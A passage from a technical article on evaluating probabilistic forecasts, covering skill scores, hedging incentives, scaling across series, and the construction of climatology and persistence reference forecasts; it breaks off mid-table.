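Suppose climatology gives a 20% chance of rain and the forecaster believes the chance is 50%. The Brier score of climatology is 0.04 on a dry day and 0.64 on a wet one. The daily skill score divides the forecast's Brier score by climatology's, so a dry day counts 16 times as much as a wet day. The forecaster therefore maximizes the expected daily skill score by reporting 1/17, or about 6%, which is lower than the climatological 20%. This report has an expected score of +0.26, while honestly reporting 50% has an expected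 score of −2.32.

For the same reason, the forecaster's best report also shifts toward climatology under the CRPS, but by less. Suppose climatology is a normal distribution with mean 18 °C and standard deviation 3 °C, and the forecaster believes the mean is 21 °C and the standard deviation is 2.1 °C. If the evaluator averages daily ratios, the forecaster's best report has a median of about 19.8 °C.

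If a forecaster's quantile score at a single level is divided by the reference's score for each outcome, the forecaster gets the best expected ratio by copying the reference. The reference's score approaches zero as the outcome approaches the reference's quantile, so the ratio becomes enormous unless the forecaster gave the same value. For a continuous outcome that can land close to that quantile, the expected ratio is infinite for every forecast except the reference's own.

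Dividing the mean score by the reference's mean score largely removes the incentive to hedge when there are many forecasts, because a single outcome barely changes the denominator. For the Brier score, Murphy found in 1973 that computing skill for each forecast individually could encourage considerable hedging, while computing it for the forecasts collectively encouraged only a modest amount and was approximately strictly proper from about 100 forecasts. In the rain example, if the other forecasts contribute their expected amount to the denominator, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% does best to report about 42% when the evaluator scores 10 forecasts and about 49% when there are 100.

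Murphy's result covers the Brier score, and Gneiting and Raftery say only that similar arguments may apply to other proper scores. The safe course for an organiser is to announce the mean score as the basis for ranking and publish the skill score alongside it. Everyone's mean score is divided by the same number, so both scores give the same ranking, as Tyralis and Papacharalampous note.

### Wheatcroft's objections

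Wheatcroft (2019) argues in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that skill scores do more harm than good for probabilistic forecasts. He objects that a skill score of 1 is unattainable, that skill scores are biased in finite samples, and that they lose the useful meaning of the original score.

A skill score of 1 is unattainable for weather forecasts. The score measures the gain over the reference as a share of the gain from knowing every outcome exactly, and errors in measuring today's weather rule out such knowledge even with a perfect model. Wheatcroft would prefer to divide by the gain of a perfect probabilistic forecast, but concedes that its score is never known in practice. For normally distributed outcomes with climatology as the reference, the best attainable CRPS skill depends only on the share of the variance that is predictable.

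| Share of the variance that is predictable | Best attainable skill score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.68 |
| 99% | 0.90 |

The ideal forecaster's skill score of 0.29 therefore cannot be improved. It means that the forecaster's quantile score is 29% lower than climatology's, not that 71% of the possible improvement remains.

To show the bias, Wheatcroft considers two forecasters whose errors are independent and equally large on average. Neither has any true skill over the other, but with N outcomes the average skill score based on squared error is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for 10 outcomes and −0.02 for 100. The bias arises because the skill score divides the forecast's mean score by the reference's, and an unusually small reference score raises this ratio more than an unusually large one lowers it. In simulations, he also found a bias in skill scores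 based on the Brier and logarithmic scores, but none in the difference between mean scores.

For quantile scores the bias should usually be small. If the forecaster's and the reference's scores are independent and each behaves like a perfect forecaster's, the average skill with N outcomes is approximately −0.6/N at the median and −0.9/N at the 90% level, which is less than one percentage point when N is 100. In practice both are scored on the same outcomes, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the bias further. The bias matters mainly for short records, where it makes the forecaster look slightly worse than the reference.

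Wheatcroft's objection about meaning is strongest for the logarithmic score. The difference between two mean logarithmic scores is the information gained, in bits, and their ratio doesn't determine it. For a continuous outcome the best possible logarithmic score is infinite, so the skill score is not informative. But he accepts that a fall in mean absolute error from 4 to 3 is a meaningful 25% reduction in distance. The quantile score is similar to the absolute error in this respect, since it is a weighted distance and, for users like the baker, proportional to a loss in money. Ordering the 75% quantile of demand instead of the average cut the baker's expected loss by about a fifth, and that fraction is the skill score at level 0.75.

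The raw difference belongs next to the percentage, because the baker still needs to know that a fifth is about 6 euros a day. Skill scores built on different measures are also not comparable. For example, the ideal forecaster's skill is 0.29 on the CRPS but 0.50 on the squared error of the centre.

### Scaling by the past error of a naive forecast

Many evaluations cover hundreds or thousands of series. A plain average of their scores mostly reflects the series with the largest values, so organisers first put the series on a common scale.

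Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *The M5 uncertainty competition*, describe a contest to forecast the distribution of unit sales at Walmart for 42,840 series, ranging from single products in single stores to the company's total. The contestants gave nine quantiles for each series and day, at levels from 0.5% to 99.5%. The organisers divided the quantile score by the series' own past day-to-day changes:

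scaled score = mean quantile score over the forecast period / mean of |today's sales − yesterday's sales| over the past.

The scaled score's denominator is the absolute error that a "same as yesterday" forecast would have made since the product's first sale. The M5 organizers averaged the scaled score over the nine quantile levels and then weighted the series by sales revenue, as *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) explains. Because the denominator is fixed before the forecast period begins, the scaled score stays proper, unlike a score divided by the reference forecast's score on the same outcomes.

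The scaled score divides a quantile score for forecasts up to several weeks ahead by the absolute error of a naive forecast that gives a single value one day ahead, so a score of 1 does not mean "as good as the naive forecast". If sales were pure normal noise around a constant level, a perfect forecast would score about 0.165. The winning team's score of 0.154 should therefore not be read as an 85% improvement on the naive forecast.

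The denominator can also be zero, which leaves the scaled score undefined. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) gives the example of a product that has sold only on the last few days, in the same quantity each day, so its past changes are all zero. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) uses the same formula and describes it as numerically stable because it avoids dividing by values near zero, but this is true only of series that have varied enough in the past. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the problem and checked that it did not affect any of the 100 forecasting tasks in their benchmark, *fev-bench*. Their version of the score uses the change since the same point in the previous season and doubles the quantile score, so its values are not comparable with those from M5.

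### Averaging ratios across series

Another approach divides each forecaster's mean score on a series by the reference's mean score on that series and then averages the ratios. The type of average matters because an ordinary average can favor whichever forecaster is the reference. Suppose A scores 1 on one series and 2 on another, while B scores 2 and 1. With A as the reference, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% worse, but A looks 25% worse if B is the reference.

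The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the ratios and then converts back, avoids this. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, whichever forecaster is the reference. Shchur and colleagues use it for their skill score, with a seasonal naive forecast as the reference, and note that changing the reference does not change the ranking of the models. The error reductions reported earlier from Ashok and colleagues are also based on geometric means, so Claude's 72.5% reduction means that its geometric mean error ratio was 0.275.

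Both benchmarks limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that a few extreme series cannot decide the result. Within those limits, very good results on easy series can still offset poor results on others. For example, a ratio of 0.1 on one series outweighs a ratio of 2 on three others. When a model fails to produce a forecast, Shchur and colleagues substitute the reference's error, so a crash counts as a ratio of 1 and is penalized less than a forecast that is worse than the reference. They also report how often each model beats a randomly chosen rival. Extreme ratios do not distort this measure, but it ignores the size of the differences and changes whenever a new model is added.

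### When forecasters skip dates

Ratios also help when forecasters choose which weeks to forecast. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The weighted interval score tends to be lower when there are few cases, so a combination of models available mostly in quiet periods would get a good average score even if its forecasts were no better.

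Their remedy, which the US Hub also used, first computes the ratio of mean scores for each pair of forecasters on the dates they share. It then takes the geometric mean of each forecaster's ratios, counting 1 for the comparison with itself, and divides the result by the same figure for a chosen reference. In the made-up example below, quiet and busy weeks are equally common, and forecaster B skips the busy ones.

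| Forecaster | Score in quiet weeks | Score in busy weeks | Mean score | Scaled relative skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 100 | 55 | 1.0 |
| A | 8 | 80 | 44 | 0.8 |
| B | 9 | none | 9 | 0.9 |

B appears nearly five times better than A on the mean score, but A has the lower, and therefore better, relative skill. This comparison assumes that B's advantage over the reference in quiet weeks would have carried over to busy ones. If B has no forecasts for busy weeks because its model breaks down when cases surge, its relative skill of 0.9 is too favorable, and no calculation on the shared dates can detect the problem.

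### Taking logarithms before scoring

The approaches described so far rescale scores after computing them. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues instead take logarithms of the forecasts and the outcomes before computing the CRPS or WIS. The resulting score is still proper.

For small errors, the difference between the logarithms of forecast and outcome is close to the percentage error. In an epidemic, it also measures the error in the predicted growth rate. Suppose weekly cases stay at 100. A forecaster whose total growth over the period is too low by 0.5 on the logarithmic scale predicts 61 cases and misses by 39. Another whose growth is too high by 0.5 predicts 165 and misses by 65. Scoring on the logarithmic scale penalises these errors equally, while scoring the case counts penalises the second more.

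The logarithmic scale also makes the expected CRPS independent of the size of the epidemic if the outcome's standard deviation is proportional to its mean. When Bosse and colleagues scored the European Hub's forecasts on this scale, the ranking of models changed, whether they grouped the results by date, place or type of target. The logarithmic scale penalized forecasts more than the original scale did for missing the start of a rise, and less for missing the fall after a peak.

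Small numbers can count for too much on the logarithmic scale. Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every value because zero has no logarithm, so a forecast of 1 case when none occur gets the same penalty as a forecast of 199 when 99 occur. More generally, *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) warns that scores such as the CRPS can rank forecasts differently after the variable is transformed. The logarithmic score does not have this problem, and the paper suggests always including it, but it cannot be calculated from a list of quantiles alone.

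Taking logarithms removes differences in size between series, but an erratic series is still harder to forecast than a steady one and gets a worse score. A reference forecast therefore remains useful on the logarithmic scale.

### Telling skill from luck

A forecaster can beat a reference by chance. Simonis, White and Ernest, in *Evaluating Probabilistic Ecological Forecasts*, compared three models that forecast how many desert pocket mice would be trapped on a plot in Arizona. Across forecasts from 200 successive starting points, a model with a seasonal pattern scored best. On the last 12 counts, a model without one scored best, because its forecasts were generally too low and those counts happened to be low.

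The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test. It uses the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each outcome, which removes the difficulty they share. If neither is better in expectation, the differences should average zero. The statistic is

mean difference / standard error of the mean difference,

and under that hypothesis it follows roughly a standard normal distribution, so values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be luck.

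The standard error has to allow for correlation between neighbouring differences, which is almost always present when forecasts are made several steps ahead. The test also assumes that the expected difference and its variability stay the same over time, that the correlation fades as cases grow further apart, and that there are enough cases for the normal approximation. A pandemic or a change of model halfway through can violate these assumptions, as can pooling neighbouring towns and treating them as independent.

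Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, show how much the correlation can matter. They tested whether the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee improve forecasts of economic growth, using an index of disagreement that appears in the discussion but not in the vote. They forecast average growth over the following four quarters at 19 quantile levels from 5% to 95%. Instead of a naive reference, they used a quantile regression on current growth and 123 public economic series, because they wanted to know what the minutes add to public data.

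Adding the index lowered the total quantile score by 4.1% and improved the forecast for 53 of the 70 targets. If the 70 cases were independent and each forecast were equally likely to win, 53 or more wins would happen less than once in 50,000 tries. But neighbouring targets share three of their four quarters, and Ortiz and Rodrigo estimate that the sample is equivalent to about 20 independent observations. Winning at least 15 of 20 cases, about the same proportion, would happen about once in 50 tries.

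The mean difference in score was −0.0253, with a standard error of 0.0098 after allowing for the overlap. A small-sample correction shrinks the test statistic by about 5%, to −2.47. The 95% interval for the difference corresponds to a gain of between 1% and 7%, so the evidence for some improvement is fairly good, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Dropping the three pandemic quarters changed the gain only slightly, to 4.0%, which gives some support to the assumption that the differences are stable.

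A test also loses its meaning if the researcher tries many signals and reports the best one. Ortiz and Rodrigo fixed their two main tests in dated records before producing any forecasts. For families of signals, they used the Holm method, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. They also included a placebo, the length of the minutes, which made the forecast 1.0% worse. A useless signal tends to make forecasts worse because the model has to estimate one more coefficient from limited data.

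Another measure, the share of paragraphs that attribute different views to different groups of participants, lowered the score by 3.5%, almost as much as the disagreement index did. It was added after the other results had been seen, and most of the improvement disappeared when the reference model was re-tuned.

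## Climatology as the reference

Climatology is a forecast that repeats the distribution of past outcomes for the same place and time of year and ignores the current weather. The word often means only an average. *Skill Score Explanation*, from the US weather service's Climate Prediction Center, uses it for the 30-year average of the quantity being forecast. A reference for quantile scores needs the whole distribution, because an average repeated at every quantile level has no spread, and a forecaster who beats it may have shown only that outcomes vary.

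### Building one for a daily series

Suppose the reference must give quantiles for a town's high on 15 May 2026. The construction has three steps.

1. Choose the years, here 1996 to 2025.
2. Take the highs from a window of days around the date in each of those years. With 10 to 20 May, that gives 11 × 30 = 330 values.
3. Sort the values and read off the quantiles. The 10% quantile is the 33rd smallest value, the median is the 165th and the 90% quantile is the 297th.

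A narrow window leaves few values, and a climatology made of M independent values has an average score worse than the true distribution's by a factor of 1 + 1/M, for a reason given below. A wide window mixes early May with late May, which makes the distribution too broad in spring. The table shows the resulting increases in expected CRPS in mid-spring, when the normal high changes fastest. The calculation uses a normal high that moves 10 °C either side of the town's annual average, daily highs that vary around that normal with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and a correlation of 0.7 between successive days.

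| Days in the window | Values from 30 years | Cost of few values | Cost of mixing dates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 150 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| 11 | 330 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| 31 | 930 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 61 | 1,830 | 0.2% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The score penalty for having few values falls more slowly than the number of values rises, because neighbouring days have similar weather. The 330 values in the third row carry about as much information as 112 independent ones. Windows of 11 to 31 days work well here, and a place with a weaker seasonal cycle could use a wider one.

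Published climatologies differ in how much they use data from neighbouring days. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017), a study of northern tropical Africa, pooled two days on either side of the date and found that this beat a climatology of the single date. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) had only seven years of lightning records, so it smoothed the daily probability of lightning much more heavily, across both neighbouring days and neighbouring places.

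*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for AI weather models, uses two versions of climatology. The average version uses a 61-day window whose weights fall to zero at the edges, which removes noise but, as the paper notes, flattens the seasonal cycle. In the town above, this flattening would put the midsummer normal about 0.2 °C too low. The probabilistic version treats each of the 30 years from 1990 to 2019 as one member. Like the first row of the table, it uses no window, so it is slightly easier to beat than it could be with one.

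### Trend and the test period

A long record gives more values, but its older years come from a cooler climate. If a town warms by 0.3 °C a decade, the average of the last 30 years is about 0.47 °C below the current normal. This raises the expected CRPS by only about 1% where the daily standard deviation is 3 °C, but by about 11% where it is 1 °C, as in parts of the tropics. Using ten years instead of 30 reduces the 11% to about 1%, but with an 11-day window the increase from having a limited number of values rises from 0.9% to 2.7%. The shorter record is therefore much better where the standard deviation is 1 °C and slightly worse where it is 3 °C. Another option is to keep all 30 years and add to each old value the warming since then, provided the trend is estimated without data from the test period.

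If a climatological reference leaves out the warming trend, forecasters can get credit just for knowing that the climate is warming. Barnston (2010) reports that seasonal temperature forecasts had more skill than rainfall forecasts partly because they correctly raised the probability of above-normal temperatures in line with warming trends. This information is real, but a reference that included the trend would also contain it.

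The record must also exclude the outcomes used to score the forecasters. If a climatology is built from n outcomes and scored on those same outcomes, its mean CRPS is half the average distance between two of them drawn at random with replacement. One draw in n pairs an outcome with itself, at distance zero, so the expected score is 1 − 1/n times that of the true distribution. For a climatology built from n earlier outcomes, it is 1 + 1/n times that of the true distribution. With 20 outcomes, the two references differ by about 10%, and using the one scored on its own data makes every forecaster look less skilful. For this reason, Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, recommend independent data, or cross-validation where no other data exist. The African rainfall study cross-validated its short satellite record by leaving out the year under evaluation each time. Its reference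 therefore included later years that no forecaster had at the time, but not the outcomes being scored.

### What beating climatology proves

If the future resembles the past, climatology is calibrated but has no resolution, because it gives the same distribution regardless of the day's conditions. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015), on solar radiation forecasts, describes a climatology taken from the verification sample as perfectly reliable by definition, so the climatology's score is the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition.

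Climatology is also the best forecast that ignores current conditions. Suppose a forecaster issues the same distribution F every day, and the outcomes over those days have the distribution G. At any threshold x, the expected Brier score is (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)). Integrating over thresholds gives

expected CRPS = ∫ G(1 − G) dx + ∫ (F − G)² dx.

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when F equals G, the climatology. Changing the forecast at random from day to day does not help, because each forecast has an expected score at least as bad as climatology's. The same holds at a single quantile level, where the best constant forecast is the quantile of all outcomes at that level. A forecaster who beats climatology in expectation must therefore be using information about the particular day.

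*DriveOddsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that generate video of how a traffic scene might continue, applies the formula separately to each situation and then averages. This splits the scores of climatology and of a forecaster as follows:

climatology's expected CRPS = U + I,

forecaster's expected CRPS = U + D.

No forecaster can reduce U, because it comes from variation within each situation. I is the average gap between climatology and the true distribution in each situation, measured by ∫ (F − G)² dx, so it reflects the information that climatology leaves out. D is the same average gap between the forecaster's distribution and the true one. The skill score is (I − D)/(U + I), which is positive exactly when the forecaster's distributions are closer to the truth on average than climatology is. For the ideal forecaster in the artificial weather example, U is 0.399, I is 0.165 and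 D is zero, which gives the skill score of 0.29 reported earlier.

A forecaster with useful information can still score worse than climatology if D is larger than I, as the forecaster who took noisy readings at face value did. *DriveOddsBench* also shows that climatology passes rank tests that pool all situations. These tests, like the frequency checks in the introduction, therefore cannot detect a model that does not use the current scene.

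Beating climatology proves skill only if the reference is the right climatology. If its record is too cool, too short or from the wrong season, a forecaster can beat it without using any information about the current weather.

### The unconditional quantile in economics

Economists call the same reference the unconditional distribution. For quarterly growth, it is the distribution of growth over all past quarters, whatever the current state of the economy. Its quantiles are the reference in a standard measure of fit for quantile regression, R¹, which Koenker and Machado (1999), in *Goodness of Fit and Related Inference Processes for Quantile Regression*, proposed:

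R¹(τ) = 1 − (model's total quantile score at level τ / total score of the sample quantile at level τ).

R¹ is a skill score against climatology at one quantile level. It is the counterpart of R² in ordinary regression, which compares a model's squared errors with those of the sample mean. *On Assessing Model Adequacy in Linear Quantile Regression* (Noh, El Ghouch and Van Keilegom, 2011) gives an example in which a variable X affects the spread of the outcome but not its centre. R² and the R¹ at the median are both zero because X does not help forecast the mean or the median. At the 90% level, R¹ is about 0.11 because the 90% quantile rises with X.

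Unlike a forecasting skill score, the usual R¹ is computed on the same data used to fit the model. Because a constant is one of the possible fits, the model cannot score worse than the sample quantile, and R¹ lies between 0 and 1. Similarly, adding a useless variable cannot lower R¹. The formula that Noh and colleagues derive implies that a useless variable in a linear model with normal errors raises R¹ by about 0.8/n on average at the median and 1.5/n at the 90% level, where n is the number of observations. With 100 observations, ten such variables would give an R¹ of roughly 0.08 at the median and 0.15 at the 90% level, even though the model has no forecasting ability.

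Koenker (2013) wrote on an R mailing list that "R-squared is evil" and that his quantile regression software deliberately did not compute an equivalent automatically, though he gave the one-line formula for users who insisted. For judging forecasts, the remedy is to estimate both the model and the unconditional quantile from earlier data and score them on later data. The R-squared equivalent can then be negative.

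### The pooling trap

Suppose two weather stations have normally distributed temperatures with a standard deviation of 1, one with mean −10 and the other with mean +10. An evaluator pools all the observations into a single climatology. The expected CRPS of this climatology is half the average distance between two random outcomes. Half the time the two outcomes come from the same station, with an average distance of 1.13, and half the time from different stations, with an average distance of 20. The overall average distance is 10.56, so the expected CRPS is 5.28.

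Each station's own climatology has an expected CRPS of 0.564. A forecaster who issues it knows nothing about the day's weather, but has a skill score of 1 − 0.564/5.28 = 0.89 against the pooled reference because the forecast accounts for where the station is.

A reference pooled over places with different climates can make forecasts look more skillful than they are. Hamill and Juras showed this with a hypothetical planet that has two small islands and unpredictable weather. Island temperatures had means of +α and −α and a standard deviation of 1, and each day's forecast was 100 random draws from the island's own distribution. They scored the probability that the temperature would exceed zero, using the pooled frequency of 50% as the reference. The forecasts had no information about any particular day, but their measured skill rose with α. By the formula for the Brier score, the skill is 0.46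 when α is 1 and 0.91 when α is 2. Differences between good and mediocre forecasters also shrink as α grows, because everyone's score is close to perfect.

Seasons cause the same problem at a single station. In the town with the 20 °C annual range, a forecaster who knows only the date would have a skill score of about 0.6 against a climatology pooled over the whole year. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, a comparison of AI and physics-based weather models, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) warn that a year-round climatology may create spurious skill for this reason.

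Giving each station its own climatology removes the false skill, but the overall skill still depends on how the stations are combined. Suppose two stations both have a standard deviation of 1, and the forecasts have no skill at the first and a skill score of 0.56 at the second. One minus the ratio of the total score to the reference's total gives an overall skill of 0.28. If the second station instead has a standard deviation of 3 and the same skill, the overall skill is 0.42, because that station now contributes most of both totals. Hamill and Juras found the same effect with yes-or-no events.

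They propose computing the skill separately for each group of cases with a similar climatology and then averaging, which gives 0.28 in both examples. This suits an evaluator who wants to know how good the forecasts are at a typical place, while the ratio of totals suits a user who pays for each degree of error wherever it occurs.

Whether places were pooled or grouped by climate made a large difference to the scores of American rain forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm in a day with the equitable threat score, which counts correct forecasts of an event after allowing for lucky hits. Pooling the whole country gave a score of about 0.415, while grouping places by how often such rain falls and averaging the groups gave about 0.28. They advise evaluators to run a climatological forecast through the whole calculation first and check that its skill comes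 out as zero.

### The penalty for a small sample

A climatology made of M past values is only an estimate of the true distribution. At any threshold x, the share of the M values at or below x varies by chance around G(x), with variance G(x)(1 − G(x))/M if the values are independent. Putting this variance into the formula for the expected CRPS gives

expected CRPS = (1 + 1/M) × ∫ G(1 − G) dx.

The penalty for estimating climatology from a limited sample is 5% with 20 values, 3.3% with 30 and 0.3% with 330 independent values. For a normally distributed outcome, the penalty is larger for quantiles farther from the median. Estimating a quantile from M values raises its expected score by a fraction of about 0.8/M at the median, 1.5/M at the 90% level and 2.2/M at the 95% level, or about 3%, 5% and 7% with 30 values.

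An ensemble forecast, a set of simulations, incurs the same kind of penalty, so comparisons are unfair when the forecast and the reference have different numbers of members. *On the effect of ensemble size* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) explains how earlier researchers dealt with this for the ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for outcomes in ordered categories. Müller and colleagues (2005) and Weigel and colleagues (2007) showed that a small ensemble can have negative skill against the full climatological distribution even though it is better than random. Müller's group recommended a reference with as many random draws from climatology as the ensemble has members, and found its score by simulation. Weigel's group derived a formula for that score.

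The next table shows the effect on the ideal forecaster, whose true skill score is 0.29. The members are independent draws from the forecast distribution or from climatology.

| Members in the forecast | Members in the climatology | Skill score on the CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.29 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.30 |

When the forecast and the climatology have the same number of members, the factor 1 + 1/M cancels and the skill score is correct. The factor nearly cancels with 50 and 30 members, the sizes of ECMWF's ensemble and of the climatology in *WeatherBench 2*. The remaining error of about one percentage point matters only when the forecasters are close to each other or to climatology. A ten-member forecast drawn from climatology would have a skill of −0.10 against the full distribution, which an evaluator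 could mistake for a fault in the forecasting model.

Ferro and colleagues also give a correction for forecasts that are not perfect. They show that adding members lowers the expected CRPS by an amount that depends only on the spread of the ensemble, not on the outcomes. To estimate the score that an m-member ensemble would have had with M members, one subtracts

½ × (1/m − 1/M) × (average distance between two members).

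The correction requires at least two interchangeable members, meaning that no member differs systematically from the others. The corrected score better measures the quality of the forecasting system. The uncorrected score is more relevant to a user who receives only ten members, because it evaluates the forecasts that the user has to act on.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Weather researchers still mostly use a fixed period of about 30 years. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) uses ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for 1990 to 2019. For each place, day of the year and six-hourly time, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the 30 values and smooths both with a weighted 31-day window. A mean and standard deviation are enough to produce quantiles for a roughly normal variable such as temperature, but for rainfall the lower quantiles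 could be negative.

Some climatologies in recent papers contain only averages, so they can serve as a reference for squared errors but not for quantile scores. *Smoothness Errors in Dynamics Models and How to Avoid Them* (2026) reuses the 61-day method from *WeatherBench 2*. *A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2025) averages the years 1985 to 2019 for each place, date and time of day, and leaves out 2020 to keep the climatology independent of the test period.

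The WeatherBench climatology covers 1990–2019 and is not corrected for climate drift, according to Google Research's *FAQ* on the benchmark's site. The benchmark's main test year is 2020, the year after the record ends. The same climatology would be a weaker reference for forecasts of 2026, which is more than 21 years after the record's midpoint. With warming of 0.3 °C a decade, its mean would be about 0.65 °C too cool, which would raise the expected CRPS by about 2% where the daily standard deviation is 3 °C and about 20% where it is 1 °C.

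The probabilistic scorecards from Google Research show CRPS skill relative to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble instead of climatology. The ensemble is a demanding reference for ranking leading models, but it doesn't show how many days ahead they remain better than climatology. To test this, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues converted the single-valued 2020 forecasts of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's high-resolution model into distributions and compared them with a seasonally varying climatology treated in the same way. All three models beat it for sea-level pressure up to ten days ahead, the longest lead time tested. For near-surface temperature and wind speed, the advantage disappeared at about ten days. A climatology pooled over the whole year was much easier to beat.

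*Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) uses climatology to compare the skill of different prediction systems per unit of energy. For weather models, it divides the squared error of five-day forecasts by that of climatology. It argues that this accounts for differences in difficulty, because a more predictable field has a better naive forecast, which is harder to beat. The argument holds for variation that the calendar predicts, but using climatology does not adjust for how much of the remaining variation is predictable, and the best attainable skill score depends on that share.

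## Persistence as the reference

Persistence is the forecast that a quantity will keep its latest observed value, for example that tomorrow will be as warm as today. It uses the current state, which climatology ignores, so it is usually hard to beat at short range. Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, argues that an expensive weather model should add value over such a forecast. She also warns that the same model will appear less skilful against persistence than against a random reference.

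A plain persistence forecast is a single number, so its CRPS equals its absolute error. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used this equivalence to plot the scores of teams that submitted only single values alongside those of teams that submitted full distributions.

The last observed value alone is too easy to beat as a reference forecast. If persistence errors are normal with standard deviation s, the last value alone scores 0.798s, while a normal distribution centered on it with standard deviation s scores 0.564s, which is 29% lower. A forecaster could therefore get a skill score of 0.29 just by adding the usual spread of errors to the reference.

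The gain from adding a spread depends on the shape of the errors. It is 25% for errors with a sharp peak and heavy tails (the Laplace distribution) and 33% for uniform errors. It also depends on the quantile levels scored. With normal errors, the gain is 23% on the nine levels from 10% to 90% and 37% on the 23 levels of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. A spread half or twice the right size still scores better than no spread.

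Adding spread to a persistence forecast improved its score on real influenza data. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports the weighted interval score (WIS) of a persistence baseline and the absolute error of its median, which is the score the last observed value would have received on its own. In 2021–22 the baseline's WIS was 16.99 admissions and its absolute error was 24.10, so the spread cut the score by 30%. In 2022–23 the figures were 67.69 and 80.05, a cut of only 15%. The baseline's 95% intervals contained only 74% of outcomes that season, so its spread was often too narrow to help.

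### Ways of adding spread

The methods below are easier to compare on one artificial series. It is a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus independent normal noise, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Values h steps apart have a correlation of 0.8 to the power h, which is 0.8 for neighbouring values and 0.64 for values two steps apart.

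**Normal errors.** The simplest method centres a normal distribution on the latest value and gives it the standard deviation of past persistence errors at the same horizon. If the latest value and the outcome each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ). In the artificial series, the error's standard deviation is therefore 0.63 one step ahead and 1.09 four steps ahead. For a town where the daily high has a standard deviation of 3 °C and the same one-step correlation, a 20 °C day gives 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of 17.6, 18.7, 20.0, 21.3 and 22.4 °C for the next day.

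A normal distribution works poorly for small counts because it can give negative quantiles. If a state had 5 deaths last week and past errors have a standard deviation of 6, the 10% quantile is about −2.7 deaths.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's baseline used last week's deaths as its median and took its spread from earlier week-to-week differences instead of assuming a normal distribution (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*). Mathis and colleagues describe the influenza version. It collects every past one-week difference for a state, adds the same differences with their signs reversed to make the distribution symmetric, smooths the result, centres it on last week's count and cuts it off at zero.

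Suppose weekly admissions were 100, 110, 130, 125, 150 and 180. The differences are 10, 20, −5, 25 and 30, and including each one again with its sign reversed makes ten. Adding these to 180 gives ten equally likely values from 150 to 210, with a median of 180. Without the reversed differences, the median would be 200 and the reference would forecast a trend. Including them removes the trend, but it also makes a fall as likely as a rise in the middle of a surge.

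The changes in this baseline's past data limit how wide its intervals can be. In autumn 2022, US influenza admissions rose from about 1,000 a week to a peak of 26,600 in early December. The hospital reporting system was only a few years old, and differences from quiet weeks were a poor guide to the surge. The baseline's 95% intervals covered 78.7% of outcomes one week ahead and 69.9% four weeks ahead, although its 50% intervals covered 49%. Taking differences of logarithms would have made the spread grow with the count, which would probably have helped in the surge.

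If a series follows a random walk, its changes from one step to the next are independent, so their variances add up. The error after h steps then has a standard deviation √h times that of one step, so a forecaster needs to estimate only the one-step error. The Hub baseline's average WIS was 35.8 one week ahead and 70.1 four weeks ahead, close to the doubling that this rule implies. The agreement may be partly luck, because two effects push in opposite directions. Epidemic waves make changes persist, which makes errors grow faster, while a batch of late-reported deaths in the latest week adds the same error at every horizon, which slows their growth. Cramer and colleagues found that the baseline's largest errors tended to come from such batches.

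In a series that returns to its mean, the √h rule makes the spread too wide. Four steps ahead in the artificial series, the rule gives a standard deviation of 1.26 instead of the correct 1.09, which raises the expected CRPS by less than 1%. Twenty steps ahead, it gives 2.83 instead of 1.41, which raises the expected CRPS by 17%. The rule is fine for a few steps, or for series such as share prices that have no fixed level to return to.

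**The latest observations as an ensemble.** Solar forecasters often use several recent values as equally likely outcomes. *An analog ensemble for short-term probabilistic solar power forecast* takes the 20 most recent power measurements for the same lead time, so a forecast for 2 pm consists of 2 pm values from recent days. The method needs no formula, but the number of values matters greatly. The table gives the expected CRPS one step ahead in the artificial series, where persistence with a normal spread scores 0.357.

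| Latest values in the ensemble | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| 1 (the bare value) | 0.505 |
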